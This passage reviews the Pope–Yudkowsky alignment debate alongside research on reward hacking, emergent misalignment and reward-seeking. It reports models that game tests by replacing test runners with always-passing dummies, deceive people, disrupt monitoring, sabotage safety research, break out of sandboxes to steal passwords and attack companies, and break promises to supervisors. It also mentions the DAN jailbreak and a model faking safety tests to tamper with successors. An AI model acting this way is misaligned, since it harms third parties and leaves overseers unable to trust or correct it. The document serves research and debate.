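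In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on documents that described reward hacks, then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's real training, where the hacks would work. They then tested the model on other kinds of task. Once it had learned to cheat, it also deceived people, disrupted monitoring, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. According to Rogero, RLHF removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

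Nobody had rewarded the sabotage, so this is evidence against the idea that a mistaken reward teaches only the action it rewards. But it supports Pope's rule, because preventing the reward hacking also prevented the wider misbehaviour. More varied safety training also worked, as did inoculation prompting, in which the developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still cheats and gets the reward, but it is now following instructions, and it misbehaves less in other situations. This is what we would expect from Pope's reply on Hibbard, where he said the effect of a reward depends on what the learner was thinking beforehand.

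The context apparently has to be present while the model is learning to reward hack. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then trained it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. The model became misaligned despite the documents.

Other teams have found much less spread from cheating to wider misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the Anthropic study at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). The models learned to cheat consistently, but wider misalignment appeared only in some runs, with scores of about 4–12% in the clearest cases.

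In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and let two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, discover the hacks for themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking. In one environment it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet training left both models' scores on Anthropic's six tests of wider misalignment essentially unchanged and close to zero. The result was the same even when the prompt called reward hacking a clear sign of "a broken, misaligned model" and training still rewarded it.

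Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight inclination to use them. In unfamiliar environments, the models often tried one exploit and gave up, whereas a model determined to get reward would have kept looking. This finding is the best experimental support for Pope's view that reward builds habits. But Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that it may not hold for stronger training, and both models became broadly misaligned when trained directly on bad examples.

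Anthropic has since run a much larger version. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its enclosure, stole passwords and attacked outside companies to get an answer key, even after describing the targets as real. It also gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

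Where there was no clear grader, the same model appeared aligned, and Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage. This failure is narrower than the one MacDiarmid and colleagues reported, but it counts more against Pope's distinction between doing and wanting. The model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to score well, and it carried out long series of harmful actions to that end.

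### Does the grader become the goal?

In a written exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky doubted that gradient descent would teach an AI "don't steal" rather than "don't get caught". One of his critics thought this claim was far too strong for the available data. The two lessons are hard to tell apart because an AI that learned either one would behave honestly while someone was checking.

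Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to test whether a model is reward-seeking, meaning that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If it is, changing those beliefs should change its behaviour. Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt is unreliable, because the model may suspect a test. They therefore trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that presented those preferences as fact.

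A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code may conclude that users like it too. So the documents always set the grader against somebody else, such as OpenAI's leaders, and a second copy of the model received documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is a subtraction:

grader gap = (rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it) − (rate when their preferences are swapped)

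A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero. To check the method, the team trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The gap was 86 points for a version of GPT-OSS 120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to reward hack, and 33 points for the original model.

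The main subject was OpenAI's o3, at several stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, o3 promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of breaking the promise:

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
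|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence on o3 also tended to grow during training, while o3's preferences between the other parties changed little, so reinforcement learning had not just made o3 more responsive to authority in general.

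This is the clearest evidence against Pope's claim that training on an objective almost never produces a goal of scoring well on it. Reasoning models get far more reinforcement learning than the GPT models he was discussing, and his claim about text prediction still stands. Højmark and colleagues also accept that a model can score well without any notion of reward. Their results cover coding tasks, and they do not show whether o3 valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But on the narrow question of whether o3 learned "don't steal" or "don't get caught", its late version had learned something much closer to the second, as Yudkowsky feared.

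The experiments also weaken Pope's argument about the biology AI. Højmark and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning often does not neatly match what it does, and that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model had written nothing about grading.

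Reward-seeking is also hard to remove by following Pope's rule. A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader wants takes good actions throughout training, so developers have no bad actions to leave unrewarded. Training against its occasional mistakes may only improve its guesses. Anthropic reported in its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It is now fixing or removing the training environments that encourage misbehaviour, which is what Pope advises, but it expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

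## Does deep learning behave as Yudkowsky's arguments suppose?

How much reward hacking matters depends partly on how fast AI advances and how strange the resulting systems are. Yudkowsky expected sudden progress and alien minds. Pope argued in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that deep learning gives little reason to expect either.

### How wide is mind space?

Yudkowsky pictured mind space as a giant sphere in which similar minds lie close together. Humans occupy one corner, and he compared them to cars of the same make and model with slightly different paint. If an AI could come from anywhere in the sphere, it would probably be nothing like a person.

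Pope called this “extremely misleading”, because real data with many dimensions hardly ever fill the space around them. They usually lie close to a manifold, a thinner shape that winds through the larger space. A bent sheet of paper sits in a three-dimensional room, for example, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. Pope pictured the minds that people could soon build as a sparse “hairball” of thin strands, and he estimated its volume with a rough product:

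range of minds ∝ range of learning processes × range of training data × variation between training runs

Pope thought AIs and humans differ little in how they learn or in the data they learn from. He argued that engineers who only wanted to model language had ended up with roughly the brain's way of learning. Their data came mostly from human writing, much of it from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. He also thought that data shape a mind far more than the learning process does, so AIs would resemble humans more than their unfamiliar machinery suggests.

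As evidence that training runs vary little, Pope cited a network with nearly 30 million weights that researchers had trained by adjusting only 40 numbers. The way they chose those numbers matters. Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, used this method:

1. Train all the weights in the ordinary way and save copies along the way.
2. Find the few directions in which the saved weights varied most. Each direction is a fixed pattern of changes to all the weights at once.
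3. Go back to the same starting weights and train again, moving only along those directions.

They first tried this on a small image classifier with 78,330 weights, which reached 83.8% accuracy with ordinary training. They saved the weights after each of 30 passes through the data, extracted 15 directions from them, and reached 85.2% by training only along those directions. Earlier teams used 7,982 randomly chosen directions and reached 58% and 70%.

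So most of the work goes into finding the directions, which takes an ordinary training run. One LessWrong commenter suspected this and pointed out that a single dimension would then be enough, since it could follow the path of the first run. The experiment repeats one run from the same starting point, so it doesn't establish Pope's conclusion that separate runs produce similar networks. Networks that differ along only a few dimensions can also be very different, since the same 15 directions connect an untrained network to one that is right 85% of the time.

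In Pope's other, more relevant example, researchers joined parts of separately trained networks and found that the parts worked together without retraining. This suggests that networks with similar designs and training data represent information similarly, though it provides little evidence about their goals.

Another commenter accepted Pope's account of manifolds but thought Yudkowsky could accept it too, because if mind space has 40 dimensions and humans differ along only three of them, humans still occupy a tiny corner of it. Pope replied that training on human data can bring an AI close to humans in the dimensions that matter for values, even if its design is quite different. A third commenter doubted that this closeness would be reassuring, because a nearly human AI might have an interest in torturing people, while an AI obsessed with paperclips would not.

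Pope is right that developers do not pick minds at random from a sphere, so the size of the sphere is weak evidence about what they will get. But his argument relies heavily on training data coming from human writing. Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at coding and other tasks. That widens the second factor in his product, and human writing does not constrain what the model learns there in the same way.

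### Smooth progress and old alignment methods

Pope listed eleven ways researchers had tried to improve AI, including networks that edit their own weights and learned optimizers that optimize themselves. Most had not worked very well. He expected those that did work to be compatible with existing alignment methods, since developers could, for example, apply RLHF to a network whose design came from simulated evolution. One item on his list was already the basis of an alignment method, Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Language models had also improved steadily in the three years since GPT-3, so he expected new advances to bring “ordinary engineering challenges” rather than make every alignment method useless.

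One commenter thought that the approaches on the list looked naive rather than scary, and that their failure did not show that the current approach would be the last. Another thought some of them might work with more computing power, as neural networks eventually did.

A commenter raised the biology AI discussed earlier as an objection to this argument, claiming that new abilities, such as designing proteins, create new alignment problems, and that a method which doesn't get to the root of the problem won't carry over. Pope proposed using RLHF on the designs themselves. He also replied that the difficulty was an old one, since researchers had long worked on getting systems to connect language correctly with other kinds of data, and he thought a partial failure was unlikely to be catastrophic. For example, a popular prompt called DAN could make ChatGPT ignore its rules, but it usually made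 the model dumber and did not turn it into a schemer.

*Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, reviews *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 “List of Lethalities”, point by point. The reviewer, who is not an alignment researcher, agreed with most of the list but largely sided with Pope on AI progress. The reviewer argued that the sharp gain in abilities Yudkowsky expected had not happened, even though developers were already using AI heavily to build AI. The reviewer also argued that the methods used on GPT-3 do not have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to get safely from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and can improve their methods at each step.

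Yudkowsky had also written that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, meaning that useful abilities bring unwanted ones with them. The reviewer thought this had turned out wrong in the way that mattered. Companies spend billions of dollars training particular skills, and those skills improve much faster than others. A commenter replied that the skills they pay for, such as software engineering, are among those safety advocates least want AI to have.

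The reviewer thought the previous four years had matched Paul Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano had expected developers to train AIs on many short tasks and early scientific advances to come from AIs working closely with people. But one commenter reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

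Another commenter on the review objected that danger can increase suddenly even when abilities improve gradually. Each model in a series could be slightly more capable than the last and pass its safety tests, but eventually one would be just capable enough to fake its results. After its developers started using it internally, it could tamper with the training of its successors. The reviewer conceded that small steps might prove "a false promise". They help if developers notice each model's failures before relying on it, but Anthropic's checks have already missed a serious failure.

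*What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also describes AI as getting a little more useful each month for years. Despite this steady progress, many experts suddenly began in early 2026 to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AIs improving AI, according to a later update.

### What Go shows about progress

Yudkowsky's example of sudden progress was the board game Go. Programs became competitive with professionals, and about a year later one beat the world champion. After another year, the AI company DeepMind had built AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, without records of human games.

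Pope replied that ability on a single task often jumps while overall ability rises smoothly. DeepMind could probably train a network to sort lists better than any human in about a second, he said, but nobody would take this as a warning about general intelligence. AlphaGo Zero did not need human examples because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. DeepMind could therefore simulate as many games as it liked and score every one. It had no such way to generate a million scientific advances and score how useful each one was.

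In mathematics, an exact score can now come from proof checkers, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by writing proofs for such a program to check. In 2024, it and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

This fits Pope's view that AI will advance furthest where answers are easy to check. But it also makes Go a better guide than he suggested, because exact scoring is now used well beyond games. Still, a proof checker can't determine which theorems are worth proving, and much scientific work has no equivalent to a proof checker.

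AI models' abilities remain uneven, as Pope predicted. His example in 2023 was GPT-4, which beat most people on difficult exams but could not reliably count the words in a sentence. *AI in 2025* found that models had improved at things developers explicitly trained them for, such as coding and vision, but not hugely at other things. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, but also notes that AI still struggles to run a business.

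This is only somewhat reassuring. Pope said that an AI could be dangerous while still worse than humans at some tasks. Breaking into a computer is also easy to score, since an attack either works or fails, and *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* describes current models as much better than its author at security research.

### Learning during inference

Yudkowsky added on the podcast that AlphaGo Zero did not get smarter as it ran, unlike people, who get smarter over their lives. He implied that progress could become even faster once AIs learned this way. Pope first took him to mean that AIs do not get better at learning during training, and gave evidence that they do. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had meant learning during inference.

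Pope then argued that continuous learning was not an untapped source of progress either. Developers usually have an AI attempt a batch of problems, score the attempts and only then update its weights, but they could interleave these steps. DeepMind could have updated AlphaGo Zero during games, though it would have needed some way to judge individual moves. OpenAI could have updated GPT-4 during conversations, but this would have cost more and let users corrupt the model with bad data. Researchers had already built systems that learn continuously, and these did not need much less data than other systems.

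GPT-4 could also learn from instructions or examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Pope concluded that current AIs were worse than people at continual learning, but called this “a deficit of degree, and not of kind”.

That may be true, but a large jump is still possible. Neural networks existed in weak forms for decades before they transformed the field, so weak continual learning does not show that a strong version would change little. Models still lacked the strong version at the end of 2025. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) points out that developers were training models in advance to use web browsers and Excel, whereas people do not need to rehearse every program they might use. It argues that this training will become pointless if models soon learn on the job.

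Nearly three years of further work had not produced the sudden burst of progress that Pope doubted, but the missing ability to keep updating a model's weights was still valuable. It would also make alignment harder to check, because the model could become different from the one its developers had tested.

### Does training have an adversary?

Pope was not persuaded by Yudkowsky's appeal to the security mindset because he considered computer security a poor guide to machine learning. Neural networks still work after changes that would ruin most machines. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. They can also double a model's size without changing anything else, whereas a rocket would explode if its fuel tank were doubled in size.

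Pope mainly argued that people who defend computers face an intelligent opponent, while people who train an AI usually don't. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers switch to whatever still works. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, gradient descent will not adapt to defeat it. Pope called such a method very close to a full solution. He suggested that developers could get closer to 100% by training several AIs and having them check one another.

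This would help greatly if the AIs failed independently. The chance that at least two out of three had bad values would be:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

But AIs trained with the same faulty reward are likely to fail together. Pope's own claim that similar training runs produce similar minds makes this more likely. Without effective cross-checking, using the method repeatedly also becomes risky. If developers trained 100 AIs independently, each with a 99% chance of having good values, the chance that all of them had good values would be about 37%.

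Pope accepted that users would attack AIs with cleverly written prompts. He thought an AI did not need to resist every possible attack, since torture could make any person act badly. In his view, it only needed to try to avoid such attacks, as people try to avoid torture. When he asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 about these attacks, they appeared to prefer not to be vulnerable to them.

One commenter answered that the danger was the AI itself. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he wanted methods that would not create one. The commenter agreed that training was neutral, but described it as a search for any program that scores well. Developers who choose the wrong data or score may therefore create an adversary, so they need the security mindset when making those choices. Another commenter added that an AI with a lasting goal has a reason to evade its restrictions, and that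 fixing each evasion favours AIs that hide their evasions.

The commenters are right that developers have to look for failures before training begins. Pope's argument shows that the training process will not work against developers, but they still have to rule out that the finished AI will work against them. This is harder when a model acts on its beliefs about its grader, as in the reward-seeking experiments, since it can behave well only because it expects the grader to reward it.

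Pope also questioned Yudkowsky's claim that people learn by breaking systems. A successful computer break-in is usually unmistakable, but alignment researchers often disagree about what counts as a failure. One example was "optimization demons", hypothetical patterns that persist by exploiting flaws in a search process. Someone built a very artificial 16-dimensional case in which gradient descent produced one. About two and a half years later, another researcher raised the number of dimensions to 1,000 and got very different results, which weakly suggested that demons would be less of a problem in larger networks. People still disagreed about what this meant for real AI.

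Pope joked that nobody would want a parenting book called “The Security Mindset and Parenting”. A commenter who lived with three small children disagreed, pointing to childproofing.

### How good is Yudkowsky's judgement?

Since alignment offers few clear tests, many people rely on an expert's sense of what is likely to work. Pope doubted Yudkowsky's judgment, partly because of a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky mocked people who expected a neural network to become intelligent because it resembled the brain. Pope and Alex Turner thought this showed that he had doubted neural networks. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had only rejected the resemblance as a reason for confidence.

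Another commenter pointed to a list Yudkowsky had made of ways to build AI. He was confident that copying a human brain or repeating evolution would work with enough resources. He was very sceptical of running advanced neural network algorithms on powerful computers, the approach that succeeded, though he did not rule it out. He had also argued that nobody could easily build a flying machine without a concept of lift. The commenter answered that the Montgolfier brothers thought smoke lifted their balloons, which flew anyway. This counts against Yudkowsky's view of what would make AI capable, but not against his separate complaint that it is dangerous to build an AI nobody understands.

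Pope's other example concerned generative adversarial networks (GANs), which can learn to generate images. In an argument with Christiano, Yudkowsky assumed that GANs had not worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said that the first try did work, after less than a day's work. A commenter counted this against Yudkowsky but had heard rumours that others had tried similar ideas and failed. Yudkowsky was wrong about GANs, but one mistake is weak evidence about his judgement as a whole.

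Pope also objected to Yudkowsky's rocket analogy. Yudkowsky said on the podcast that he must be wrong about something, but that it would be surprising if a first-time rocket builder's mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope replied that Yudkowsky was more like an outside critic predicting the rocket would fail than its builder, and that if such a critic is wrong about rockets, the rocket's chances of success should usually go up.

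A defender replied that engineering projects turn out harder than expected more often than easier. Another commenter pointed out that critics make mistakes too. For example, someone might foresee that a spacecraft will burn up on re-entry without thinking of heat-resistant tiles. Pope's argument is stronger here. The defender's reply is a reason to distrust optimistic builders, but not a reason for Yudkowsky to stay as pessimistic if one of his own arguments fails.

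According to *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, Yudkowsky often says that he can know where the rocket will land without predicting its path, so people should not judge him by his forecasts of the next few years. The reviewer replied that some of his critics had predicted the path quite well and might understand the mechanics better. One commenter said that this was true of basically only Christiano, and that his lead over Yudkowsky was not huge. Another, who had agreed with Christiano's arguments at the time, said that deferring to Yudkowsky's institute would have led to bad predictions.
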